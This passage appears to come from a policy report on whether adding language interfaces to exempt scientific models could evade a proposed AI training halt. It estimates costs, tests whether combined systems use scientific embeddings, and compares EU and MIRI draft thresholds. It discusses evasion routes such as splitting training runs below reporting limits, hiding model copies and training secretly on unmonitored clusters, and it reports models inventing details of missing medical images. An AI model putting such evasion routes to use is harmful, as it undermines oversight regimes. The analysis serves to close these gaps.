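| 359 million | 19.2% | 23.8% | 4.0% |
| 949 million | 57.8% | 68.5% | 13.7% |

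GPT-2 shows that a model with 140 million parameters can write fluently, but at that size MobileLLM-R1 could hardly do school mathematics. The largest MobileLLM-R1 could do most of it but still failed most of the programming problems, so it would probably make a poor agent for a system like Zephyrus, where the language model has to write a program for every question. These tests don't measure planning over a long task, but a model that can't write a short program is unlikely to be able to plan a research project.

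Small models can also store only a limited amount of knowledge. After training on science solutions alone, the largest MobileLLM-R1 scored 45.6% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. It scored 40.4% when trained on mathematics and programming solutions instead. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reasoning and factual knowledge that is worse in smaller models.

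A developer can't easily avoid the trade-off by training only on text about one science. Zhao and colleagues trained models, leaving a different collection of text out of each. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a broad selection of educational web pages, hurt performance the most in general knowledge, mathematics and programming alike.

These results suggest that about 100 million parameters might be enough to describe data in familiar terms. Following a short argument takes closer to 1 billion, and writing reliable programs takes more than that. Fesser and colleagues used models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters for questions about disease.

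Even small models depend on larger ones. Qwen3-8B was trained partly on the answers of much bigger Qwen3 models. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to filter texts when they worked out their training mixture, and larger models had written most of the worked solutions they used. A developer with no access to any language model would lose that help and might need more compute to get the same result. The cost of a retrofit therefore depends on which language models people can still use during a halt.

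### If open-weight language models stay in circulation

Scher and colleagues expect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to remain in use. They estimate that in mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and point out that the parameters of many would be public before a treaty took effect. They conclude that governments could not feasibly stop people from using these models, although they could stop large amounts of further training. Their draft treaty does not prohibit ordinary use, and it lets data centres keep running old models under inspection.

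In this situation, the earlier estimate for a whole project still holds: $14,000 to $65,000 of computing, plus staff.

A university laboratory or a small company could afford this. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and estimate that 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size could train the protein connection in 15 hours. An outsider could find it harder to get access to the scientific model than to pay for the chips.

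The halt would also stop the supply of new open-weight models, so the strongest one available would be the best released before the halt began. The later a halt starts, the more capable that model is likely to be.

### If language models are available only through supervised services

Governments could instead require companies to keep their language models on their own servers and let only approved customers use them. Many companies already keep their parameters private, so for them the main change would be official supervision.

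Tool calling would still work. The tools would cost about $6,000, and a question that needs a long weather forecast would cost 10 to 40 cents. This would be the cheapest retrofit in any of the three situations, but it would depend on the provider's permission. The provider could see that a customer was sending results from a protein model and could refuse to process them.

Training a connection would also require the provider's help, because the service would have to send back gradients, as Google's servers did for ELIXR. Without that help, the customer could still train small classifiers and use them as tools, but only for properties chosen in advance.

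Access would therefore depend more on approval than on money. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries outside the treaty could lose access to AI models offered as online services, which would rule out this kind of retrofit there.

Approved customers could still collect a service's answers and use them to train their own small language model. At the prices estimated earlier, 100,000 long answers from a large open model would cost about $2,500. Supervisors would have to look for this copying as well as for dangerous questions.

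### If governments ban language training and withdraw old weights

The strictest version would ban all new language-model training and require everyone to delete or hand over the parameters of existing models. Developers could then lawfully build only very simple interfaces. For example, ESM3 could keep its keywords, and a program could turn the output of an X-ray classifier into fixed sentences such as "There is fluid around the left lung." These interfaces need no language model, but users could not hold a conversation with them.

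Anyone who wanted more would have to break the law, most easily by keeping an old copy of a trained model. Qwen3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick, so someone who hid a copy would pay no more for a retrofit than when open-weight models were legal.

Someone without a copy of a trained language model would have to train one in secret. Training on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 11 days for the hypothetical model in the first table, about six weeks for the largest MobileLLM-R1, four and a half months for the Commission's example, more than four years for Qwen3-4B and almost nine years for Qwen3-8B. A small hidden cluster could therefore produce a language model that describes data and does some reasoning, but not one like those used in the best recent retrofits.

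Developers would still know how to train language models if the existing parameters were deleted. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with all their training data, code and intermediate versions. The larger model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as the equivalent Qwen3 model. Repeating that run would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $3.6 million. A developer with a saved copy of the data and code could skip much of the research but would still have to repeat the computation.

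The developers of the largest scientific models would already have enough computing power to train a small language model. Training the hypothetical 1-billion-parameter model would add only 0.6% to the compute stated for ESM3, and the Commission's example would add 7%. Training Qwen3-8B would take 1.7 times as much compute as ESM3 itself. Teaching language to ESM3 directly, by training its 98 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, would take 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 100 times as much as training a separate model with 1 billion. For these developers, the ban would therefore depend on inspectors noticing text in the training data.

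Training examples could also become more expensive. Copies of published question sets would probably still be available, but a developer who needed 100,000 new examples would have to generate them from templates for about $12,000 or pay ordinary annotators about $100,000.

European law gives some support to the idea that governments can withdraw a model. The European Commission can order the company that supplies a general-purpose model to recall it from the EU market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a recall doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

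The chip inspections that Scher and colleagues themselves propose offer a better argument against the view that use can't be prevented. If inspectors can check what large data centres are running, they could also forbid those centres to run old language models. That would stop companies from offering the models to millions of customers, but it would do little to stop a laboratory from connecting one to a protein model. An 8-billion-parameter language model runs on a single GPU, so inspectors would have to check individual computers.

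## Does the finished system use what the scientific model has learned?

Some combined systems depend heavily on the scientific model, while others rely almost entirely on the language model. In tests published in October 2026, scrambling the DNA left one DNA system just as accurate but reduced another's accuracy from 99% to chance.

A fluent answer doesn't reveal which kind of system produced it, because the language model can also take clues from the question. If a question names the gene PFN1 and the pathway that builds actin filaments, the likely answer is the nerve disease ALS, whatever the DNA looks like. The language model can also rely on its memory of its training text. The early image system Frozen, for example, scored almost as well with every picture blacked out.

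### A four-part test

Suppose a system answers questions about proteins. Researchers can find out where its answers come from by taking four measurements on the same set of questions:

1. **The language model alone.** It gets the question without any embeddings. To make the comparison fair, it should first train on the same questions and answers as the combined system, because that training also teaches it which answers are common.
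2. **A simple classifier on the embeddings.** A very small network learns to predict the answer directly from the scientific model's embeddings, without a language model.
3. **The combined system.**
4. **The combined system with shuffled embeddings.** Each question comes with the embeddings of a different protein from the test set.

Shuffling the embeddings between proteins is a better test than blanking them out, because a system that has never been given a blank input may fail for that reason alone. Shuffled embeddings look normal but belong to the wrong protein.

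| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Language model, combined system and shuffled system score the same; classifier does no better than guessing | The embeddings hold little that helps with this question, and the language model answers without them |
| Same, but the classifier scores well | The embeddings hold the answer, but the language model ignores them or the question already gives it away |
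| Combined system beats the language model and loses its advantage after shuffling | The system uses the embeddings |
| Same, but the combined system scores below the classifier | The system uses the embeddings but misses some of what they hold |
| Combined system beats both the language model and the classifier | The language model adds knowledge of its own, or the classifier was too simple |

### What a connection cannot add

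Information theory limits how much any connection can achieve. Let Q be the question, along with any other text the language model receives. Z is the embeddings, A is the true answer and B is the answer the system gives. For someone who already knows Q, the amount that B reveals about A is

I(A;B|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|B,Q)

where H is the average remaining uncertainty, in bits. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers starts with one bit. The limit is

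I(A;B|Q) ≤ I(A;Z|Q)

The answer given can't reveal more about the true answer than the embeddings do. The proof uses the fact that the language model works out B from Q and Z, perhaps with some random choices. Once Q and Z are known, B therefore reveals nothing more about A, and I(A;B|Q,Z) = 0. There are two ways to add up what Z and B together reveal:

I(A;Z|Q) + I(A;B|Q,Z) = I(A;B|Q) + I(A;Z|Q,B)

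The second term on the left is zero and the last term can't be negative, which gives the limit.

For example, suppose half of a set of proteins are enzymes and the embeddings carry 0.42 bits of information about which ones are. No system that receives only the question and the embeddings can classify more than about 86% of the proteins correctly. A projection layer can put that information into a form the language model can use, but it can't add to it.

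The language model's training still matters. If the embeddings show that a protein contains a certain pattern, the language model may have learned from text that proteins with this pattern bind zinc. The embeddings may also only identify a well-known protein, and the language model then supplies its function from its training text. That also satisfies the limit, although the scientific model has contributed little more than the protein's name.

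The scientific model has the same kind of limit, because its embeddings can't contain more information about the answer than the raw protein sequence does. But its training makes that information easier to use, which is why Llama 3.1 described proteins much better with an encoder than when it read the amino acids as letters.

The classifier in the four-part test also takes only Z as input, so its score gives a minimum for how much information the embeddings contain, and a better classifier might find more.

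### PQA and the nearest known protein

Carrami and Sharifzadeh (2024) made most of these comparisons for proteins in *PQA*. They froze the protein model ESM-2 and Microsoft's small language model Phi-2, and trained only the connection between them on a single A100 or H100 GPU. Their dataset covers 257,167 proteins, and the test proteins were at most 50% similar to any in the training set.

The table gives F-scores for the first two questions and the share of correct answers for the third. A cofactor is a small molecule or metal ion that a protein needs in order to work.

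| System | Is it an enzyme? | Where in the cell is it? | What is its cofactor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 alone, with no extra training | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Connection trained without ESM-2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Small classifier on ESM-2's embeddings | 0.86 | 0.89 | not tested |
| Combined system | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Copying from the most similar training protein | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

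Phi-2 alone is too weak a comparison because it was not trained on these questions. The version without ESM-2 had the same training as the combined system but received only simple codes for the amino acids. The combined system clearly outperformed it, so ESM-2 contributed.

On location, the combined system scored well below the classifier, so it failed to use information that was in the embeddings. On enzymes, it scored slightly higher than the classifier, which Carrami and Sharifzadeh had treated as an upper limit. They suggest that the language model's knowledge explains the higher enzyme score. A simpler explanation is that the trained connection extracted more information from the embeddings than the classifier did.

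They ran a related check rather than swapping embeddings between proteins. They scrambled the order of the amino acids in half the proteins and trained the system to tell whether each protein was real. It got 99% right, compared with 51% for the version without ESM-2, so information about that order was reaching the language model.

Replacing the language model made more difference than replacing the protein model. With the largest ESM-2 tested, switching from a version of GPT-2 to Phi-2 raised the cofactor score from 0.32 to 0.54. With Phi-2, switching to a protein model over 40 times larger raised it only from 0.51 to 0.54. All of these protein models were far smaller than the 98-billion-parameter ESM3, so the trend may not continue with larger ones.

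The last row of the table shows the results of using BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar sequences, to find the closest training protein and copy its answers. This beat the combined system on most questions. *Rethinking Text-Based Protein Understanding* (2025) compared retrieval with language models directly and, according to *QProtFuse* (2026), found that simple retrieval can outperform language models built for proteins. Zhuang and colleagues' results with Evolla suggest the same. A system can therefore write a good description of a protein by recognising its relatives, without having learned how proteins work.

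To test for more than that, Carrami and Sharifzadeh removed even distant evolutionary relatives of the test proteins from the training data. BLAST's cofactor score fell to 0.21, while the combined system scored 0.57. The combined system also did better than BLAST on enzymes and location. But when asked to name the chemical reaction that a protein speeds up, it scored 0.09, down from 0.58 on the easier test, while BLAST scored 0.52. These results, which come from one training run, suggest that the system had learned some general signs of simple properties but still needed to have trained on a protein's relatives to answer the hardest question.

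### BioReason with the DNA scrambled

*BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) connects the smallest Evo 2 to Qwen3 and compares the combined system with each of its parts. For the comparison, Qwen3 received the DNA as plain text and was trained on the same tasks, while Evo 2 got a small trained classifier. The first of the three tasks is the disease question that Fesser and colleagues later used. In the other two, the system must say whether a mutation is harmful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

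| Model | Which disease? | Harmful? (mutations in coding DNA) | Harmful? (insertions, deletions and similar changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 with a classifier | 88.3 | 70.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 alone | 93.5 | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| Combined | 97.2 | 80.2 | 83.9 |

The improvement highlighted in the paper's abstract, from 88% to 97% on the disease task, is over the DNA model. The gain over the language model is less than four points, or 11 of the 290 test questions. On harmful mutations, the combined system did far better than Qwen3 alone and beat the DNA classifier. This is better evidence that it used Evo 2, though the combined system received the gene's name and the classifier didn't.

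Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, then ran the missing check on the disease task, using the versions of BioReason that Fesser and colleagues had trained. They scrambled the letters of each DNA sequence and ran it through Evo 2 again. Accuracy was 84.7% before and after. The scrambling changed 101 of the 1,449 answers, so the embeddings had some effect on the language model's answers, but they didn't make it more accurate overall. Removing the gene's name reduced accuracy the most.

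Scrambled DNA is unnatural, so Fang and colleagues also paired the real DNA from one question with the text from another. BioReason gave the answer that matched the text 97.9% of the time.

The questions explain much of this. In 1,284 of the 1,449, the same text always goes with the same disease, so DNA can add nothing for a model that has learned the pairings. The DNA classifier can still score 88%, probably because the DNA around a mutation shows which gene it is in, which the text also states. In the notation above, the embeddings hold plenty of information about A, but Q already supplies almost all of it.

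Only the other 165 questions could show whether the DNA helped. On these, a classifier using Evo 2's embeddings got 73.6% right, and a predictor using only the text got 70.8%. So even with a perfect connection, these embeddings might have added little accuracy.

Reinforcement learning raised BioReason's accuracy from 82.3% to 84.7%, but scrambling the DNA made no more difference than before. Fang and colleagues found no consistent increase in reliance on the DNA across 42 trained versions. The high DNA scores that Fesser and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence that Evo 2 contributed much.

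BioReason's explanations were also unreliable. On 145 held-out questions, the version trained with reinforcement learning always gave the mutation as a T changing to a C, which was right for 7.2% of the mutations that replaced one letter with another. When Fang and colleagues trained BioReason to name the changed letters, it got 67.1% right with real DNA and 12.2% with scrambled DNA. But most of the held-out questions used DNA sequences that were also in the training data. On new sequences it got 14.8% right, little better than always guessing the most common change (11.1%), and its disease answers still hardly depended on the DNA.

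A related protein system, BioReason-Pro, made little use of embeddings that held more useful information. It receives these embeddings from ESM3, along with text that includes another program's predictions of the protein's functions. Scrambling the protein changed the system's score from 0.855 to 0.856. Fang and colleagues also tested whether it could tell which proteins in a family bind DNA. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BioReason-Pro scored 0.736, while a simple classifier on ESM3's embeddings scored 0.830. A classifier that read the embeddings after the projection layer scored 0.898. The projection can't have added information, so training it presumably made the existing information easier to read, but the full system still used that information poorly.

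Other systems passed the same kind of test. ChatNT, which answers questions about DNA, identified one kind of boundary between sections of a gene with 98.8% accuracy, and scrambling the DNA cut this to 50.2%. Its questions contained no text about the particular sequence, so the DNA was its only source of information about it. When a protein's name suggested a different answer from the protein itself, Prot2Text-V2 gave the answer that matched the protein 97.0% of the time. Developers can therefore build systems that use the scientific model, but good test scores don't guarantee that a system does.

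### Image systems that overlook their own encoders

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with photographs. They compared image-language models with direct readouts of the same image encoders on six visual tasks. One task was to pick which of four points in one picture corresponded to a point marked in another. The image encoders held the information needed for these tasks, but the full systems often did no better than chance.

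Fu and colleagues could still read the information at every layer of the language model, with about the same accuracy as from the encoder. Training a few extra vectors to place in the prompt helped only slightly. They concluded that the main problem was the language model's ability to interpret what it received.

Liu (2026) reports in *Seeing but Not Believing* that image-language models often find the relevant part of a picture but make too little use of it. Highlighting that part improved accuracy without any training. Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three systems built on CLIP in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* and found that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in the image embeddings. This is compatible with the information limit if the details are spread across many vectors and the language model combines them.

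### Medical questions without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six sets of questions about images, three of them medical. They left out the images and didn't tell the models that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The models also made up details of the missing images, and when asked for a diagnosis from a missing scan, Gemini 3 Pro often named a serious disease.

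These percentages make the images seem less important than they are, because they include correct guesses. On a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with images and 43.8% without. Without images, it kept 71% of its score but only 57% of its advantage over random guessing, which would get 20% right.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10%. A model can evidently infer many of the answers from the wording and choice of questions, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that it can read X-rays. This doesn't show that the other models ignore X-rays when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do.

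They proposed removing every question that any of the tested models can answer without the image. This cut the microscopy set from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The method keeps questions whose wording leads models to the wrong answer, so the new score is probably too low.

Changing the image is a more direct check than removing it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that when researchers altered well-known visual illusions, many models gave the same answer as before. These models had apparently recognised the illusion and recalled the usual explanation.

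### What this implies for a very large exempt model

Suppose a developer trains an exempt protein model with far more compute than the cap allows for language models. The developer then connects it to a public language model, and the combined system writes software and plans long projects well. Officials suspect that the protein model has developed general abilities of its own.

A first test could be to give the same tasks to the language model alone, after equivalent training, and to the combined system with embeddings from unrelated proteins. If both score the same as the combined system with the correct embeddings, the language model supplied the ability. This is the likely result for a system that only adds language output, because its encoder receives only the protein, not the question or programming problem in the prompt.

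The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so the embeddings have no uncertainty to remove. The difficulty is in computing the answer, so the information limit doesn't settle this case. A protein model with a general ability to reason could help only if the developer found a way to give it the problem, for example by training the protein model itself on text.

Researchers could test for such an ability by training two networks of the same design on the same text. One would start as the finished protein model and the other with random parameters. If the protein model learned to reason with much less compute, its scientific training would have given it something useful beyond biology. A third network, first trained on scrambled proteins, would show whether any long training run gives the same advantage.

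None of the experiments described here showed that a scientific model already had general ability, but they weren't designed to look for it. They tested for specialist knowledge, such as whether a mutation is harmful or a protein binds DNA, and mostly used small scientific models. In ChatNT, and probably in BioReason's mutation tasks, the scientific model did contribute this kind of knowledge. A very large exempt protein model might make a combined system much better at biology without making it any better at planning or AI research.

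Even if the combined system gained nothing from the protein model, officials couldn't conclude that the protein model had no general ability. BioReason-Pro failed to use information that a simple classifier could read, and a better connection might have used it. Officials would also have trouble using a classifier to check for general reasoning, because a classifier learns from labeled examples, and nobody knows how to label a protein model's embeddings for general reasoning.

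## How do actual and proposed rules count a retrofit, and could they be drafted to hold?

Neither the European Union's rules nor the MIRI draft treaty would stop a developer from adding a natural-language interface to a large weather model. The European rules would at most require some documentation, and the MIRI draft wouldn't require the developer to report the added training. But the MIRI draft doesn't exempt models based on output type, so it would already have restricted the weather model.

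If a halt contained the exemption, the harm from a cheap retrofit would depend on the halt's purpose. Lawmakers could close some gaps by rewording the rule, but tool calling is hard to cover with any wording.

### The European criterion

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. Language includes text, speech and computer code.

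The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion", which is weaker than a legal presumption. The AI Act sets a presumption only at 10^25 FLOP. Above that level, a general-purpose model normally counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. (The provider is whoever develops the model, or pays for its development, and puts it on the market under their own name.)

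The Commission first proposed a much lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explains that several of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it decided were not typical of the models the Act should cover. The change matters to a developer who trains a small language model for a retrofit. The largest MobileLLM-R1, at 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, would have exceeded the draft threshold but is well below the final one.

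A separate rule covers companies that change someone else's general-purpose model. They become the provider of the changed model only if they significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the change used more than one third of the original model's training compute. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses one third of 10^23 FLOP instead, or one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, as the European Commission's FAQ confirms.

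The one-third rule doesn't apply to developers who modify their own general-purpose models. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release.

The Commission chose one third because it expects that much extra training to change a model significantly, and it acknowledges that few current modifications are so large. In a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues describe how hard it is to decide when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one. They recommend experiments to check whether measures of the modification predict the change in behaviour. Retrofits are a good reason to doubt that compute predicts it. A model that could only forecast the weather may become part of a system that can write essays and software, after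 an addition that uses a tiny fraction of the one-third threshold.

The criterion doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dated 30 July, still gives 10^23 FLOP. It dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the July date looks like a slip, since the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating a compute threshold from 2023, although tens of models were about to pass it. That is presumably the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which wouldn't affect most retrofits.

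The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. An unclear case such as a retrofit would therefore probably come up in those discussions long before it reached a court.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

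Scher and colleagues use three compute limits, and none of them depends on what a model produces:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a training run needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which means training a model further after its main training run. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty also counts as post-training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans all training.

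A training run is any process that optimises an AI system's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training a projection layer therefore counts as one, but writing prompts or tools does not.

Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must hand over its code, training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer can use only techniques on an approved list. The international technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

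The technical body can also make exceptions for particular activities. An exception might let a developer train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples of such activities. It doesn't list weather forecasting, but the head of the technical body can add any activity he or she considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes it. MIRI's later summary of the treaty keeps the same three limits and still ties the exceptions to the purpose of the training.

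### A weather model given language

Suppose a company trains a weather model with 10^24 FLOP and connects it to Qwen3-8B, an existing language model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the connection takes another 10^20 FLOP, the earlier estimate for a system like Aquilon. That is about four and a half hours on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Limit | FLOP | The connection as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
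| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 | 1% |
| MIRI draft, ban on post-training | 10^23 | 0.1% |
| EU, general-purpose criterion | 10^23 | 0.1% |
| EU, one third of the weather model's compute | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.03% |
| EU, one third of Qwen3-8B's compute | 6 × 10^23 | 0.02% |
| MIRI draft, ban on training | 10^24 | 0.01% |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 0.001% |

The weather model on its own falls outside the European rules for general-purpose models because it closely matches the European Commission's weather example, which also assumes 10^24 FLOP.

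How the rules apply to the combined system depends on whether officials count it as one model or two. If they count it as one, that model generates text and its parts took 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 28 times the threshold. The Commission would still exempt it if it could do only a narrow range of tasks, but it contains a language model that can discuss almost anything, so the company would be the provider of a new general-purpose model.

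If officials see two models inside a larger system, the company has far fewer duties. The weather model stays outside the rules, Alibaba remains the provider of Qwen3-8B, and the company is the provider of the system. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes a similar case in which a company puts an existing model into a chatbot and becomes the provider of the chatbot. The two-model reading probably fits the Act better, because the Act treats models as components of AI systems. Building the connection would have to take 6,000 times as much compute before the company became the provider of a modified Qwen3-8B.

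The guidelines contain a rule for adding up compute when a developer combines the parameters of several models. But the Commission wrote it for the systemic-risk test, and its examples are merging, averaging and starting from existing parameters. It doesn't mention joining two frozen networks with a small trained connection. If the rule applied to that case, the total would be 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 needed for a presumption of systemic risk.

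The gap is larger if a different company adds the language interface. The one-third rule covers companies that modify a general-purpose model, and the weather model isn't one. If officials applied the rule anyway, the second company would fall far below the limit and wouldn't become a provider. But the original developer made only a weather model, so the system could contain a new general-purpose model that has no provider. The Commission could avoid this by treating the second company as the developer of a new model, but the guidelines don't explain when it would.

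Adding only language input also has odd results. A weather model that accepts written instructions still doesn't meet the criterion, but a model that generates medical scans could meet it once it accepts them, because it would then turn text into images.

On the strictest reading, the company would have to document the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, but it wouldn't need permission to build the system. These duties might not apply to a company that used the system only for its own research, since they begin when a provider puts a model on the market.

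Under the MIRI draft, the weather model needs approval from both inspectors before training starts. The ban covers runs that exceed 10^24 FLOP, so a run of exactly that size is not banned. If the company trained the connection in the same run, the total would be 1.0001 × 10^24 FLOP and the run would be illegal. The company can legally add language in a separate run a week later, and it doesn't have to report that run because it is below 10^22 FLOP.

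The company would not need a monitored data centre either, because a cluster of 16 H100s is small enough to escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect a run of 10^22 FLOP to take about a week on a cluster that size, assuming the chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation it would take 18 days, about a hundred times as long as training this connection.

The draft's articles on definitions and training don't say whether to add the compute of two models when someone connects them, or how to count several runs in a row. On 16 unmonitored H100s, a company could finish about 20 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP in a year. Together they would use nearly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the limit for post-training, but each run would be too small to report. The draft allows the technical body to propose changes to the definitions, which could fix this.

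Governments that sign the draft also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. An official could use this clause against a dangerous retrofit of any size. The clause would be hard to use against this retrofit, because the language model was already public and the new part only helps it discuss weather.

### What is the halt for?

A government might want a halt in order to prevent general agents, limit the total compute used for training, or keep untrained people from using powerful scientific tools. The exemption works differently for each of these aims.

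Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with general agents, which are AI systems that can plan and carry out long tasks in many fields. For these systems, a cheap retrofit defeats the exemption only if the scientific model adds to the system's general abilities. In the weather example, the planning and programming come from Qwen3-8B, which people could already use. No experiment has yet shown a scientific model adding such abilities, though few researchers have looked for them in very large scientific models.

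The exemption would fail if it let developers teach language to an exempt model on a large scale. MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP helps prevent this, because it is only enough to train all 98 billion parameters of the largest ESM3 on about 170 billion tokens of text, less than 0.5% of what Qwen3 trained on. A drafter who exempts the original scientific training should therefore keep the limit on any later training.

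A model also doesn't need to produce language to be dangerous. A developer could train a model to operate a computer through mouse clicks and key presses, and argue that its outputs are actions rather than language. Another developer could train a model to design faster AI chips by producing circuit layouts. A test based only on language could exempt both models without any retrofit. The European rules let officials disregard the output type when a model is unusually general, but that might not cover a narrow chip-design model.

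A government might instead want to limit total training compute, perhaps because it doesn't trust anyone to judge which models are safe. A retrofit hardly matters for this purpose, because the exemption has already allowed the large training run. Adding 10^20 FLOP to a run of 10^24 increases the total by 0.01%.

Large exempt runs also make it easier to break the treaty quickly. A data centre that trains a weather model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days could use 10^24 FLOP to train a language model in one day. Inspectors would have to notice the change of training data almost immediately. Without an exemption, they could ask why such a large run was happening.

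If the aim is to keep scientific tools away from people without training, a cheap retrofit defeats the exemption, which relies on the model being hard to operate. A protein model that needs specialist software and an understanding of its outputs is hard for most people to use. A language model with the right tools removes much of that difficulty, and an AI system has already built working tools for AlphaGenome in about three hours. The interface would still make mistakes, and the user would still need a laboratory to make a protein.

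Easier access to weather models is mostly a benefit, since uses such as a farmer asking about next week's frost are harmless. A government worried about easier access to biological models would do better to restrict particular ones than to cap training at 10^24 FLOP. Many of the models that concern it would fall below that cap, so they wouldn't need the exemption.

### Classifying the combined system

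One way to repair the exemption is to add up the training compute of every network in a system and count the system as producing language if any part of it does. The weather model with Qwen3-8B would then count as a language system of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the MIRI cap would forbid it.

European law already has a similar rule for systems with risky uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank, explains that a company whose changes make an AI system high-risk may become its provider and then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, even if it didn't build the original. A halt could likewise make whoever connects two models responsible for the combination.

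Written this simply, the rule would forbid far too much. Training Qwen3-8B alone took more than 10^24 FLOP, so connecting it to anything would exceed the cap. A hospital could lawfully use Qwen3-8B and an 87-million-parameter X-ray encoder separately, but could not connect them. Drafters could avoid this by applying the rule only to systems that contain a model trained under the exemption.

Even with that change, it is unclear where a system ends. If a language model uses a weather model as a tool, the two may belong to different companies and run on different continents. Biomni can use 150 tools, and an official would have to decide whether to add up the compute behind all of them. A language model that can browse the web could read the output of any exempt model with a public website, even if neither developer planned it.

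Drafters could draw a clear line by covering only trained connections, but developers would then switch to tool calling, which costs less anyway. That would be tolerable if the halt were meant to prevent general agents, because the language model would gain only a source of forecasts or protein predictions. The rule would do little to limit who can operate a protein model, since tool calling can also make one easy to use.

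### Capping compute whatever the output

A government could avoid the retrofit problem by dropping the exemption. All training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal without permission, as in the MIRI draft, so developers could no longer get around the rule by training an exempt model and then adding language to it. Inspectors could measure compute without deciding what a model's outputs mean. Dropping the exemption is also the only redraft that limits total training compute.

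At present it would hinder science fairly little, because only two of the scientific models described earlier, the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2, appear to exceed the cap.

The cap would cover more scientific models if governments had to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year as methods improve. If that continued for five years and governments lowered the cap at the same rate, it would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21. It would then cover a weather model like Aurora and the 7-billion-parameter ESM3, although neither would have become more dangerous. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods to prevent this, so the outcome depends on how well those restrictions work.

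Larger scientific models would need an official exception, which the United States or China could veto under the MIRI draft. Either country could block a medical project because it benefited a rival. Scientists who want the exemption want it largely to avoid depending on such approval.

Exceptions also recreate the retrofit problem on a smaller scale. Once the technical body has approved a protein model trained with 10^25 FLOP for medical research, the model's owner could add a language interface with a training run too small to report. The draft provides for supervision of the original training but doesn't specify whether any conditions apply to the finished model. Drafters could fix this with one sentence that ends the exception if the owner connects the model to a language model without permission.

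### Controlling the weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who has them can modify the model or connect it to another. A halt could require the weights of every exempt model to stay in approved data centres, and could require a licence to connect them to a language model. Exempt models above 10^24 FLOP would be expensive and few, so inspectors could track them. The European Commission considers control of the weights when it decides who has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through an online service.

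The rule would have to stop the data centre from releasing embeddings and gradients as well as weights. A developer can train language output using only stored embeddings, and an outsider could use gradients from the data centre to train language input.

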